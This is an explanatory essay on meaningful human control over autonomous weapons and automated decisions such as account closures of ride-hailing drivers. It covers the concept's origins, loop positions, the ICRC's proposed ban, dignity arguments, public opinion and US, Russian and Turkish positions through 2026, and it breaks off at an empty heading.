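# Where Meaningful Human Control Is Required: Autonomous Weapons, Decisions About Workers and Other High-Risk Uses of AI

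## What meaningful human control is

Meaningful human control is a standard for machines that could act without a person. It requires that a person has the information, time, competence and authority to change what the machine does, and can answer for the result. British campaigners coined the phrase in 2013 in a dispute about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The broader question, which extends beyond weapons, is which decisions a person must control when a machine could make them, and how much control each kind of decision needs.

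Being present when software makes a decision does not by itself give a person control over it. Suppose an armed drone circling over a road in a war zone fires at a vehicle because its software matched the vehicle to a type on its target list. An officer could be watching the drone's video feed. To control the strike, the officer would have to know why the software picked this vehicle, who is in or near it and what the missile will do to them, and would have to be able to stop the launch. Or suppose a ride-hailing app closes a driver's account, ending his work for the company, because software found a pattern in his trips that it associates with fraud. An employee could have a queue of such flagged accounts. To control the decision, the employee would have to see the trips behind the fraud flag, consider an innocent explanation for them, and be able to keep the account open despite the software's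 result.

### Where the phrase came from

In a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, the UK Ministry of Defence described a drone that finds a target and reports to a supervisor. It added that letting the drone fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the rules of war. Two years later a defence minister told the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. In *Killer Robots* (2013), the British group Article 36, which works on legal controls over weapons, compared the two statements. It pointed out that a promise of "human control" excludes very little, because somebody always sets some parameters of a mission. It asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three requirements: adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the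 weapon's effects; a positive action by a person to start the attack; and accountability for the outcome.

People soon dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned that they were using the shorter phrase, "meaningful human control", for control over a weapon system, over its critical functions, or over each attack. These are different requirements, since a commander who switches on a drone for a week controls the weapon in some sense but may not control any of its attacks.

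By May 2014 the phrase was a major theme in the talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) tried to define it by looking at how soldiers already use weapons. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have seconds to decide, and everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers. Yet few people would say that the pilot lacks control. Horowitz and Scharre therefore rejected a stricter proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, which required "full contextual and situational awareness" and a means of aborting any attack. On the second requirement, they observed that nobody can recall a stone from a sling. They proposed instead that operators should make informed,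 conscious decisions and know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and that designers should test the weapon and militaries should train people to use it.

Their method produces a definition that fits every weapon now in uncontroversial use, so the definition cannot be used to show that some of that use already involves too little human control. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, left open how far current practice should set the norm, since militaries already work with limited control. They started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding, does not exercise substantive control. They treated everything between those points as a matter for negotiation.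 They used "meaningful" to mark what still had to be defined, and Moyes, writing for Article 36 (2016), thought "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be just as vague.

The phrase has since spread beyond weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave a philosophical account of it that covers self-driving cars as well as weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, apply it to surgical robots, medical diagnosis and content moderation, but concede that it still has no universally accepted definition.

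### In, on and out of the loop

A person's position is usually described in relation to the loop, the cycle in which a system senses, selects and acts. A person is in the loop if each action needs that person's approval. For example, a drone does not fire its missile until an officer consents, and a driver's account stays open until an employee confirms the closure. A person is on the loop if the system acts without approval but the person watches and can stop it. People are out of the loop if no one can intervene before the action takes effect, as when a system closes a driver's account and he finds out when he cannot log in.

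The *CNAS Primer on LAWS for UN Delegates* (Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler, 2015) explained lethal autonomous weapons to diplomats as weapons that operate without a human in the loop. The phrase "in the loop" is convenient, but it describes a person's place in the process and not what the person can do there. Horowitz and Scharre give the standard example, in which someone sits in a room and presses a button every time a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. That person is in the loop for every shot but has no idea what the shots hit.

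Control can also fail for reasons other than the button-presser's ignorance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a person may influence one part of a process while the morally important part lies elsewhere, may be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the system can do. An employee who can approve or reject each closure, but cannot change the rule that flags several hundred drivers a day, is in the first situation. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite conflicting evidence, can also make an approval meaningless, even when the facts are on the screen.

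A person may also have meaningful control without authorising each shot. In 2015, at least 30 countries had defensive systems that could shoot down incoming missiles and rockets faster than a person could approve each shot. Operators set the rules under which such a system may fire, decide when to switch it on, and turn it off when the situation changes. These operators are "on the loop", and Horowitz and Scharre count their control as meaningful. It seems at least as meaningful as that of the man with the light bulb.

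### Four working conditions

Information, time, competence and authority are a better test than position, and each has roots in the weapons debate.

The first requirement in almost every version is information. For the drone, this means knowing why the software selected the vehicle, who is nearby, what the attack is for and what the warhead would do. This information can become outdated. Article 36 argued that, in equally complex environments, a user has less control over a weapon that operates over a larger area or for longer, because people move and the commander's own aims may change. No single person needs to know everything, since pilots rely on lawyers and intelligence staff, but someone has to put the information together and make a judgment. For the closed account, the equivalent is the trip records, the rule or score that raised the flag, and the driver's side of the story. An employee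 who sees only "fraud risk: high" has none of the evidence behind that conclusion.

The two cases differ most in how much time people have to decide. They must decide before a missile in flight arrives, and may have to decide before a vehicle enters a crowded town. Few account closures have a deadline of this kind, so when an employee has only thirty seconds per case, it is because the company set that limit. If the company worries about further losses, it can suspend the account for a day while someone reviews the case.

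Competence means knowing both the subject and how the system tends to behave, because good information is of little use to someone who cannot interpret it. The officer needs training on which things the drone's sensors confuse in heat, in dust or at dusk. The employee needs to know that a road closure can send dozens of honest drivers on the same unusual detour, and that the software may classify the detour as fare padding.

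Meaningful human control also requires the authority to change the outcome, which is the condition organisations can most easily remove without anyone noticing. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already presupposes this authority. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to cancel or suspend it in certain circumstances, which they can do only if they have the power to give that order. Liu and Xu give a civilian example in which a doctor disputes the output of a diagnostic tool. The tool must allow a correction, and the correction must take effect. An employee who can attach a comment to a closure but cannot reverse it lacks this authority, whatever else she knows. So does an officer who may formally refuse a strike but whose superiors treat the software's target list as an order.

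All of the conditions must be met, because more of one does not make up for the absence of another. The conditions also explain why accountability belongs in the definition. It is unfair to blame an officer who had four seconds to decide and no usable information. If nobody else can fairly be blamed either, the result is what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

### Tracking and tracing

All four conditions concern a person close to the decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted an account that could also include the many people further from it in modern systems, such as programmers, managers and legislators. They borrowed from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, philosophers of free will who hold that a person is responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. If people act through a mechanism that includes a drone or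 an algorithm, the same two tests can apply to the person and machine together.

The first test, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and it covers what the system would do in other circumstances as well as what it actually does. For example, a targeting method tracks the presence of children at a target if it would report any children who were there and would report none if they were absent. The system must also act on that information. If the commander would not fire on a vehicle with children in it, the weapon must hold fire when children are inside.

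A good record does not prove that a system is tracking what it should. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies with great success until researchers found that it was detecting the snow in the background of most wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Fraud software could fail in the same way. Suppose it flags drivers who cancel many trips, because fraudsters often do. It would also flag a driver who cancels many trips because passengers threaten her, since it is tracking cancellations rather than fraud, even if it scores well overall.

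The second test, tracing, requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its effects. The test is modelled on the case of a drunk driver, who cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Similarly, a pilot whose collision-avoidance system leaves no room to act may be responsible for failing to check it before take-off. If the pilot did check it, responsibility can pass to the designers. In the ride-hailing company, an engineer might understand the fraud model but not think of herself as dismissing anyone, while a manager might accept responsibility for dismissals but not know how the model works. Tracing would then fail because neither person has both kinds of understanding.

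Unlike the four conditions, which list an operator's powers, this account requires the machine to follow human reasons well. It is looser about whose reasons those are. They can be those of designers or lawmakers, so a system might pass with nobody present at a particular decision. Article 36 would not accept that, since it wants people to deliberate, legally and morally, about each attack. The account also leaves room for dispute over which reasons are relevant, such as whether a company's wish to save on support staff counts when software closes a customer's account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends.

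Scott Robbins (2024), whose analysis Liu and Xu discuss, found that each word in "meaningful human control" can be read in several ways. "Meaningful" may describe the control, the person fit to exercise it, or the things in life that people should not hand over. The "human" may be the designer, the operator, the person affected or a government, or the word may only describe a human-like way of deciding, which a machine could in principle supply. "Control" may apply to the training data, the outputs, or the choice to use the system at all. Some of these readings conflict, because a requirement that a machine could meet alone does not require a person. This ambiguity is a fair objection to the phrase as a slogan, but the objection is weaker once a speaker names the person, the decision and the powers involved. Anyone who claims that a system is under meaningful human control should have to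 name them.

### Before, during and after use

People can exercise control before, during and after a system's use. Before use, they design and test the system and set its limits. For the drone, these include the types of target, the area and the hours of operation. For the app, they include the conduct that can trigger an account closure and the strength of evidence required. During use, people approve or veto the system's actions. Afterwards, control means investigation, punishment and compensation on the military side, and on the company's side a review by a person who can reopen the account and restore lost pay.

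Roff and Moyes proposed this sequence for war and insisted that each stage depends on the others, so the earlier stages cannot replace judgment in use. A general who approves a campaign does not thereby control the attacks within it, because the campaign can look acceptable as a whole even when individual strikes are unlawful. The same is true of someone who approves a fraud policy, which can be right about most drivers and still wrong about a particular one.

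How much later control can make up for weak control earlier depends on what the decision does. A review can restore a driver's account, though it may not make up for the rent he missed, but it can do nothing for the people in a vehicle that a weapon has hit. This is a reason to concentrate control over force in the moments before impact. How much of the control over work may come afterwards is open to argument.

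Views then divide into five positions. The first is to ban machines that choose people as targets. The second is to leave control of weapons to commanders and existing law. The third is to require that a person make the decision when someone's job is at stake. The fourth is to match the amount of human control to the risk in every setting, and the fifth is to judge systems by their results rather than by who or what decides.

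## The case for banning machines that choose people as targets

Supporters of the first position want a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people. They include the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which assists the victims of war and promotes the law that protects them; Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups; Human Rights Watch; and the Holy See. The ICRC told governments in June 2026, in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, that it does not want to ban every autonomous weapon. A gun that automatically shoots down missiles heading for a ship could stay in service, but a drone that searches a battlefield for human figures and fires at them would be banned.

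Both weapons use sensors to measure things like heat, shape and speed, and fire when the measurements fit a target profile, a general description of what to attack. The person who switches the weapon on knows the profile and the area, but usually cannot know who or what will match the profile, or when. Supporters of a ban can accept this when the target is a missile but not when it is a human being.

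### The ICRC's proposal

The ICRC has called for binding rules since 2021 and explains them most fully in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon outright. The first is unpredictable weapons, whose design or use prevents the user from understanding, predicting and explaining how they work and what they will do. The ICRC expects this ban to rule out some swarms and many weapons that rely on machine learning, especially if they keep changing after activation. The second is weapons that target people directly, whether by design or because of how someone uses them.

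Other autonomous weapons would remain legal but could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Users would have to limit how long the weapon operates, the area it covers and the number of times it can strike, and could use it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. As far as feasible, a person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and switch it off in time. Where that is not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism that destroys or disables it. Under these rules, an army could send a drone to look for tanks over an empty stretch of desert for an hour, but not over a road that civilians use.

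By the summer of 2026 a group of government experts had a draft that would prohibit weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, and would require human judgement and control. The draft did not ban targeting people, and it no longer limited the weapons' use to military objectives by nature, as earlier versions had. In August the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a clause to restore that limit and another to prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", along with any whose target profile otherwise represents people. The ICRC still considered the draft good enough to start negotiations. In November governments agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but left open whether it would be binding, as A News reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*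 (2026).

The Stop Killer Robots campaign wants a combination of prohibitions and restrictions similar to the ICRC's. It would prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (A News, 2026). The second prohibition may go further than the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, since a weapon could behave as expected and still leave nobody able to stop it.

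### Why people are different from objects

A tank is a military objective almost regardless of what its crew is doing. A civilian bus becomes one only while it serves a military purpose, such as carrying troops. If the army gives the bus back before the weapon finds it, the weapon destroys a civilian bus. Tanks are also easier to recognise. According to the ICRC, a weapon that looks for the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship, but one that looks for utility trucks taken over by soldiers could easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

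In this respect, people are more like the bus than the tank. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers gain protection when they surrender or when wounds, sickness or unconsciousness leave them defenceless.

Carrying a weapon does not show whether a person is a civilian, because civilians may carry rifles to guard their animals or homes. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected from attack if he wants them for himself, but he is a lawful target while he is taking them to the enemy. The two thefts could look identical from the air. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt.

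Surrender is hard to recognise too, partly because the law prescribes no single way of doing it. Belgium and France, among others, treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A soldier bending to put down a rifle makes some of the same movements as one about to raise it. An injured soldier may lie still, wave incoherently from pain, or crawl towards the enemy's lines in search of a medic, and a sensor could register the crawling as an advance. The ICRC argues that using weapons that miss these signs in large numbers could breach the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

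Human soldiers also misread these situations, and the ICRC acknowledges that such judgements are already difficult for people. But a soldier who is unsure can shout a warning, wait, or ask someone who has been watching the building. A weapon that fires whenever a shape matches its target profile does none of this unless its designers anticipated that kind of uncertainty.

### The argument from the law of war

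The ICRC bases a legal argument on these differences. International humanitarian law places duties on people. For example, the duty to take precautions falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A machine can do technical work in an attack, such as measuring a vehicle's speed, but a person has to determine whether the attack is lawful and remains accountable for that decision.

Whether an attack is lawful depends on the circumstances. Under the principle of distinction, attackers must tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, as they are at the time of the attack. Under the principle of proportionality, they must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. No formula converts civilian harm into military advantage, and both change over time. Destroying a radar station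 may bring a large advantage when aircraft are about to fly past it but little the next day, and the street beside it may be empty at night and crowded at noon.

A person using a rifle or a guided missile can make these judgements about a particular target shortly before the strike, but with an autonomous weapon the last guaranteed human judgement is at activation. The ICRC therefore treats every strike as an attack that began when a person switched the weapon on, although lawyers and states disagree. On the ICRC's view, the user must be satisfied in advance that any strike the weapon could make will be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time before it switches off.

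A commander may be able to reach that conclusion about a weapon that searches for warships in a small, empty stretch of sea. For a weapon that searches for people, the commander would have to know that nobody who fits the profile is a civilian, or will surrender or collapse before the weapon fires. Limiting the area and duration of its use reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it, because a person's status can change within seconds. The ICRC therefore finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing.

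The duty to take precautions, which includes calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, also supports the case for a ban. The law may require an attacker to use another available weapon if it would let someone intervene or leave time to warn civilians. The ICRC adds that technical features, such as a timer that deactivates the weapon, do not satisfy the duty by themselves.

The argument's conclusion is about risk, and a significant risk can justify either restrictions or a ban. Suppose an officer has watched a trench for hours, has seen only enemy soldiers in it, and activates an anti-personnel weapon over it for two minutes. A soldier might surrender in that time, but he might also surrender while an artillery shell is in the air, and nobody proposes to ban artillery for that reason. It is hard to see why the law should treat the officer's choice as worse than shelling the trench.

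The ICRC's answer relies partly on the history of landmines, which it regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons because they explode when someone steps on them, without anyone deciding to attack at that moment. Governments first agreed on restrictions in 1980, then on stricter ones in 1996 that called for fences, monitoring and limits on how long mines stayed active. In 1997 most states concluded that restrictions were not enough for mines set off by people, and banned them. They left mines designed for vehicles legal, so there is a precedent for treating weapons that target people differently from those that target objects. The officer at the trench may be careful, but a treaty also has to deal with what other users will do with the same weapon. The ICRC warns that police could use it against people outside war, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that armed groups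 could acquire and modify it.

The landmine precedent is weaker in one respect, because by 1997 governments could look back on years of injuries, while the case against anti-personnel autonomous weapons is mostly a forecast. The ICRC sees an advantage in acting early. Governments prohibited lasers designed to blind people before armies had used them in battle, so no army had to give up something it relied on, whereas anti-personnel mines persist because military powers have been reluctant to give them up. The ICRC says armies still typically use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, so they would have little to give up under a ban on targeting people. That pattern may not last. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) cited growing reports that armed forces are already testing and deploying autonomous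 weapons.

A more serious weakness is the claim that only humans can reliably assess the context. The ICRC supports this claim with legal reasoning and examples, not with trials of recognition systems, and these systems are improving. A machine may one day recognise raised hands at night better than an exhausted soldier does. The thief's intentions are harder to recognise, since the evidence for them may lie in a conversation the day before. If machines came to make fewer of these mistakes than people, as some defenders of the machines expect, the legal argument would lose much of its force.

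### The argument from dignity

Some supporters of a ban object less to a machine's errors than to letting it decide whom to kill. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on unlawful killings, asked the Human Rights Council to assume that autonomous weapons could obey the law of war and would save lives overall. He argued that letting a machine decide whom to kill might still be wrong in itself, and that if it is, technical competence could not make it right. A year earlier, the philosopher Peter Asaro had argued that justice in killing requires a human to deliberate about the particular case, and that an automated process cannot do this in a human's place.

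A young sentry outside an ammunition depot is a lawful target. A person deciding whether to kill him can understand that he has one life, does not want to lose it, and will be grieved by others. Knowing this, the person may conclude that the attack is necessary, or may hold fire even though the law would permit the shot. An autonomous weapon detects an upright, warm shape near a building, without understanding that someone is about to lose his life. The commander who activated the weapon understood what death is but did not know that this sentry would be there, so the sentry dies without anyone having considered whether he should. Heyns thought that this reduces a person to an object and removes even the slim chance of appealing to the humanity of whoever is on the other side.

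The Holy See holds a similar view. Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 in June 2024 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being", and asked them to work towards a ban. The Vatican's reason, given in a note on AI the following January, is that these weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgement.

The ICRC relies on this argument less. When it adopted its position, the ICRC (2021) quoted its earlier report on ethics, which listed the loss of human dignity together with the loss of human agency and the diffusion of moral responsibility. In that report, the ICRC thought the three combined could "perhaps" rule out autonomous weapons against people. It now argues for the ban on the grounds that these weapons are ethically unacceptable and that using them risks breaking the law.

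One could reply that an artillery shell does not understand what a life is either. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that a weapon's autonomy does not worsen the injury to the victim's dignity, because it makes no difference to the person under attack whether a pilot or a program released the bomb. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who thinks there are good reasons to prohibit autonomous weapons, advised opponents in 2019 not to rest their case on dignity alone, because much of the dignity argument against these weapons also applies to other ways of killing in war.

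A defender of the ban can answer that the shell does not choose anyone. A gun crew fires it at a certain place and time, and somebody has decided that the people there may die. They may decide carelessly, or from a map, but the decision is about those people. With an autonomous weapon, people leave part of that decision to be settled later by a sensor reading. The defender's concern is whether someone who could understand the loss has considered the people who will suffer it, so it does not matter that the shell understands nothing. A mine also leaves part of the decision open, because it kills whoever happens to set it off. But that hardly counts against the argument, since most states have banned anti-personnel mines, even if they did so because of the mines' indiscriminate effects.

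This answer works against the comparison with a well-aimed shell, but less well against some other comparisons. A crew that shells a wood because enemy troops are probably in it has not considered anyone in particular. The officer who watched the trench for hours before switching on an autonomous weapon has come much closer to doing so. Dignity therefore seems to require that a person make a real judgement about the people an attack will kill. By that standard, some ordinary bombardment would be wrong, and a few narrow uses of autonomous weapons might be acceptable.

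The ethical argument also does not fit the ICRC's line between people and objects very well. A weapon that picks out a tank by its shape may also kill the crew, whom nobody has considered either, yet the ICRC would allow this where no civilians are present. A study that the ICRC quoted in 2021 recognised that the ethical concerns could extend to military vehicles, aircraft and buildings with people inside. The legal argument gives a better reason to distinguish a soldier on foot from a soldier in a tank, because a tank's status is more stable and a sensor can recognise a tank more easily.

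### What the public thinks

Supporters of a ban also appeal to public opinion, for legal as well as political reasons. Under the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision of the law of war, people in cases that treaties don't cover remain protected by the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience". Supporters can offer opinion polls as evidence of those dictates.

The campaign itself commissioned the largest international polls from the research company Ipsos. In 2018, 61% of respondents in 26 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons. According to Amnesty International USA, two-thirds of these opponents were concerned that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54% were concerned that the weapons would be unaccountable. A second poll, in 28 countries in December 2020, asked about weapons that select and attack targets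 without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch reported in *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) that 62% were opposed, 21% in favour and 17% unsure.

In more recent American polls, the answers depended heavily on the question. Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 US adults on 6–8 March 2026 for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. In the resulting *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment, not be left entirely to artificial intelligence systems". A smaller majority, 57%, opposed ever letting AI-controlled weapons "decide on their own when to take a human life", with no person having the last word, while 29% would allow it. Some people apparently want human judgement in general but would accept exceptions. In a poll of 1,976 US adults on 25 February 2026, 49% supported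 research on AI-controlled weapons but not their deployment, and 21% favoured deployment, according to *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington.

Opinion also changes with what rivals do. In a Gallup survey of Americans that Axios reported in *Many oppose AI weapons* (2025), 48% opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. When Gallup asked respondents to suppose that other countries had developed the weapons first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%, according to Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. This suggests that at least some opponents do not believe the weapons are wrong whatever the consequences.

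In January 2026, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), with 1,000 respondents in each of nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were. A defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention" had the least support in every country. But people who objected to lethal autonomy on principle were not broadly more hostile to the other military uses, and the best predictor of support across all six was whether respondents thought AI benefits society. The survey did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people might answer differently.

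These results are good evidence that unease about machines that kill on their own is widespread and not limited to campaigners. They cannot show whether such weapons would misread a surrender, or whether killing someone without human judgement wrongs that person. They are also a poor guide to opinion on the ICRC's proposal, because none of the questions distinguished weapons that target soldiers from weapons that target tanks. Some respondents may want a person to approve every lethal strike, which goes further than the ICRC's proposal, while others may object only to weapons that target people, which is a narrower objection than the poll suggests.

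## The case for leaving control to commanders and existing law

Russia, Turkey and the United States all accept that people must control autonomous weapons, but they have resisted a treaty that would define that control. In their view, international humanitarian law already binds anyone who uses a weapon, whatever software it runs on. They think a commander who knows the target, the terrain and the weapon can decide within that law whether somebody should approve each shot, supervise the weapon, or only set its limits beforehand.

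### What the three governments want

Russia's delegate told a meeting in September 2026 that he saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions or prohibitions on autonomous weapons, which he said offered big advantages from the standpoint of humanitarian law. He called human control an important part of obeying the law but said its forms and methods "should be left up to states to decide", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

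Turkey had set out its view a few days earlier, hours before the government experts adopted a text that calls for control and human judgement. Turkey was ready to accept the text but first put its interpretation on record. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its delegate said the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Under this reading, a person could authorise a mission in advance, and the weapon could then navigate and protect itself within the mission's limits. Turkey reads the word "must" as repeating duties that each state already has, and it has not joined the First Additional Protocol, which contains several of the duties the ICRC relies on. It also said the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

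The United States is more willing to discuss details. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the State Department feared a treaty would hamper legitimate and even life-saving uses of the technology in the countries that obeyed it, and offered non-binding principles based on Pentagon policy instead. A Reuters report in Al-Monitor (2026) still listed the United States, with Russia, among the opponents of new binding rules. At the experts' session in March 2026, American officials would not accept fixed thresholds of control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. By September the American delegation was praising the agreed text on human judgement. It asked for several more years of work on how existing law applies to these weapons and on when a state should review a weapon again after modifying it. It also suggested that states voluntarily share how they carry out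 their duties.

### Why existing law might be enough

The three governments can start from the ICRC's own point that legal duties fall on people. The law already forbids an attack if the commander cannot direct the weapon at a lawful target or limit its effects as the law requires. Replacing a pilot with software does not create a gap in the law, because somebody still decides to use the weapon and has to justify that decision.

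Commanders can meet their duties without approving each strike. Suppose an air force wants to destroy the radars that guide an enemy's anti-aircraft missiles. Its staff confirm that no civilian radar in a certain valley sends out a similar signal, then program a drone to search only that valley for forty minutes and to crash into an empty hillside if it finds nothing. Nobody approves the strike when the drone finds a radar, but people have already decided what it may attack, where and for how long, and those decisions largely determine whether the strike is lawful. A rule requiring live approval would make the drone depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam. If the link failed, the air force might bomb the site with a less accurate weapon.

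The right amount of control also varies by mission. A weapon that is safe in the valley could be dangerous over a town with an airport. Any single level of control would be too strict for some missions or too loose for others, so opponents of a treaty prefer to let each mission's commander choose.

They also argue that a fixed rule could ban weapons that spare civilians. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) called achieving the new technology's humanitarian benefits one of the main challenges for governments. A 2018 American paper gave examples such as munitions that disarm themselves, software that shows commanders where civilians are, and robots that reduce the need to shoot quickly in self-defence. A soldier at a checkpoint may fire at a car that fails to stop because he could be killed if he waits, but a robot can wait until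 it detects a weapon because the worst outcome is losing the robot.

These arguments are strong against a rule that a person must approve every shot, but weaker against the ICRC's proposal, which would allow the drone in the valley as long as no civilians were there. Several of the American examples do not need an autonomous weapon. A map of where civilians are can help a human gunner, and a robot at a checkpoint can wait just as long under remote control. The ICRC's ban would do serious humanitarian harm only if machines could choose human targets more accurately than soldiers do. Russia's delegate gave no example of such a machine, and the claim that machines could do this is a forecast, as is much of the case for a ban.

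Another argument is that a country obeying a treaty might give up an advantage without being able to check whether its enemy had done the same. Two drones can look identical even though one waits for a person's approval and the other does not, and a government could turn one into the other with a software update. India told the September meeting that states "inhabit different security realities". The difficulty of telling such drones apart is a good reason to doubt that governments could verify a treaty, but it also makes it harder to trust a government that promises to control its weapons properly without one.

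### The American directive

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, shows in detail how a military can control autonomous weapons through its own policy. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not define which level of human judgement is appropriate. In another 2018 paper, the United States told the experts in Geneva that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and situations, and even between functions of the same weapon. It added that people can exercise judgement without manually controlling a weapon, through broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. The directive therefore does not require a person to approve each shot. The officer who sends the radar-hunting drone into the valley exercises judgement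 when she launches it, and if her information about the valley is good, that level of judgement may be appropriate.

Other parts of the directive make the phrase more specific. The Pentagon must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and must train the people who use it. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator. These rules address the information and competence that control requires, but the Pentagon decides how much of each is enough.

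Most weapons that choose their own targets must also pass a senior review twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary for research must also approve it the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition the second. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

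Some weapons are exempt from this review, though not from the requirement of human judgement or from the law:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, such as a missile that homes in on a chosen aircraft
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles
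- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels against objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming a drone's electronics

The directive exempts some weapons that choose their own targets from review by senior officials, but only for attacks on objects. Like the ICRC, it therefore treats a machine that selects people as a more serious matter, but it requires a review where the ICRC wants a ban. A gun that selected enemy soldiers by itself could pass that review and enter service.

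### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedures American forces use to decide what to attack. It did not announce the change, which Bloomberg reported in June after obtaining the document. A new chapter on the future describes a move from "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

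The chapter describes what the Pentagon expects but does not authorise any particular weapon. The document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and makes commanders responsible for the effects of attacks in their area whatever automated tools they use. It acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

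A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, which goes beyond what the directive requires. The Pentagon could change that practice without breaking any rule, and the new doctrine suggests that it may want to.

A presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The deadline passed in September, but by early December the Pentagon had apparently not published a new directive. It may have finished one without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until a successor appears, the 2023 directive is the best public evidence of how much human judgement the United States requires.

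The Pentagon has moved quickly to acquire more autonomous weapons. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The order also told a small office to coordinate investment in autonomy and design a faster way to test and field it. Further instructions followed two months later, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

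### The dispute with Anthropic

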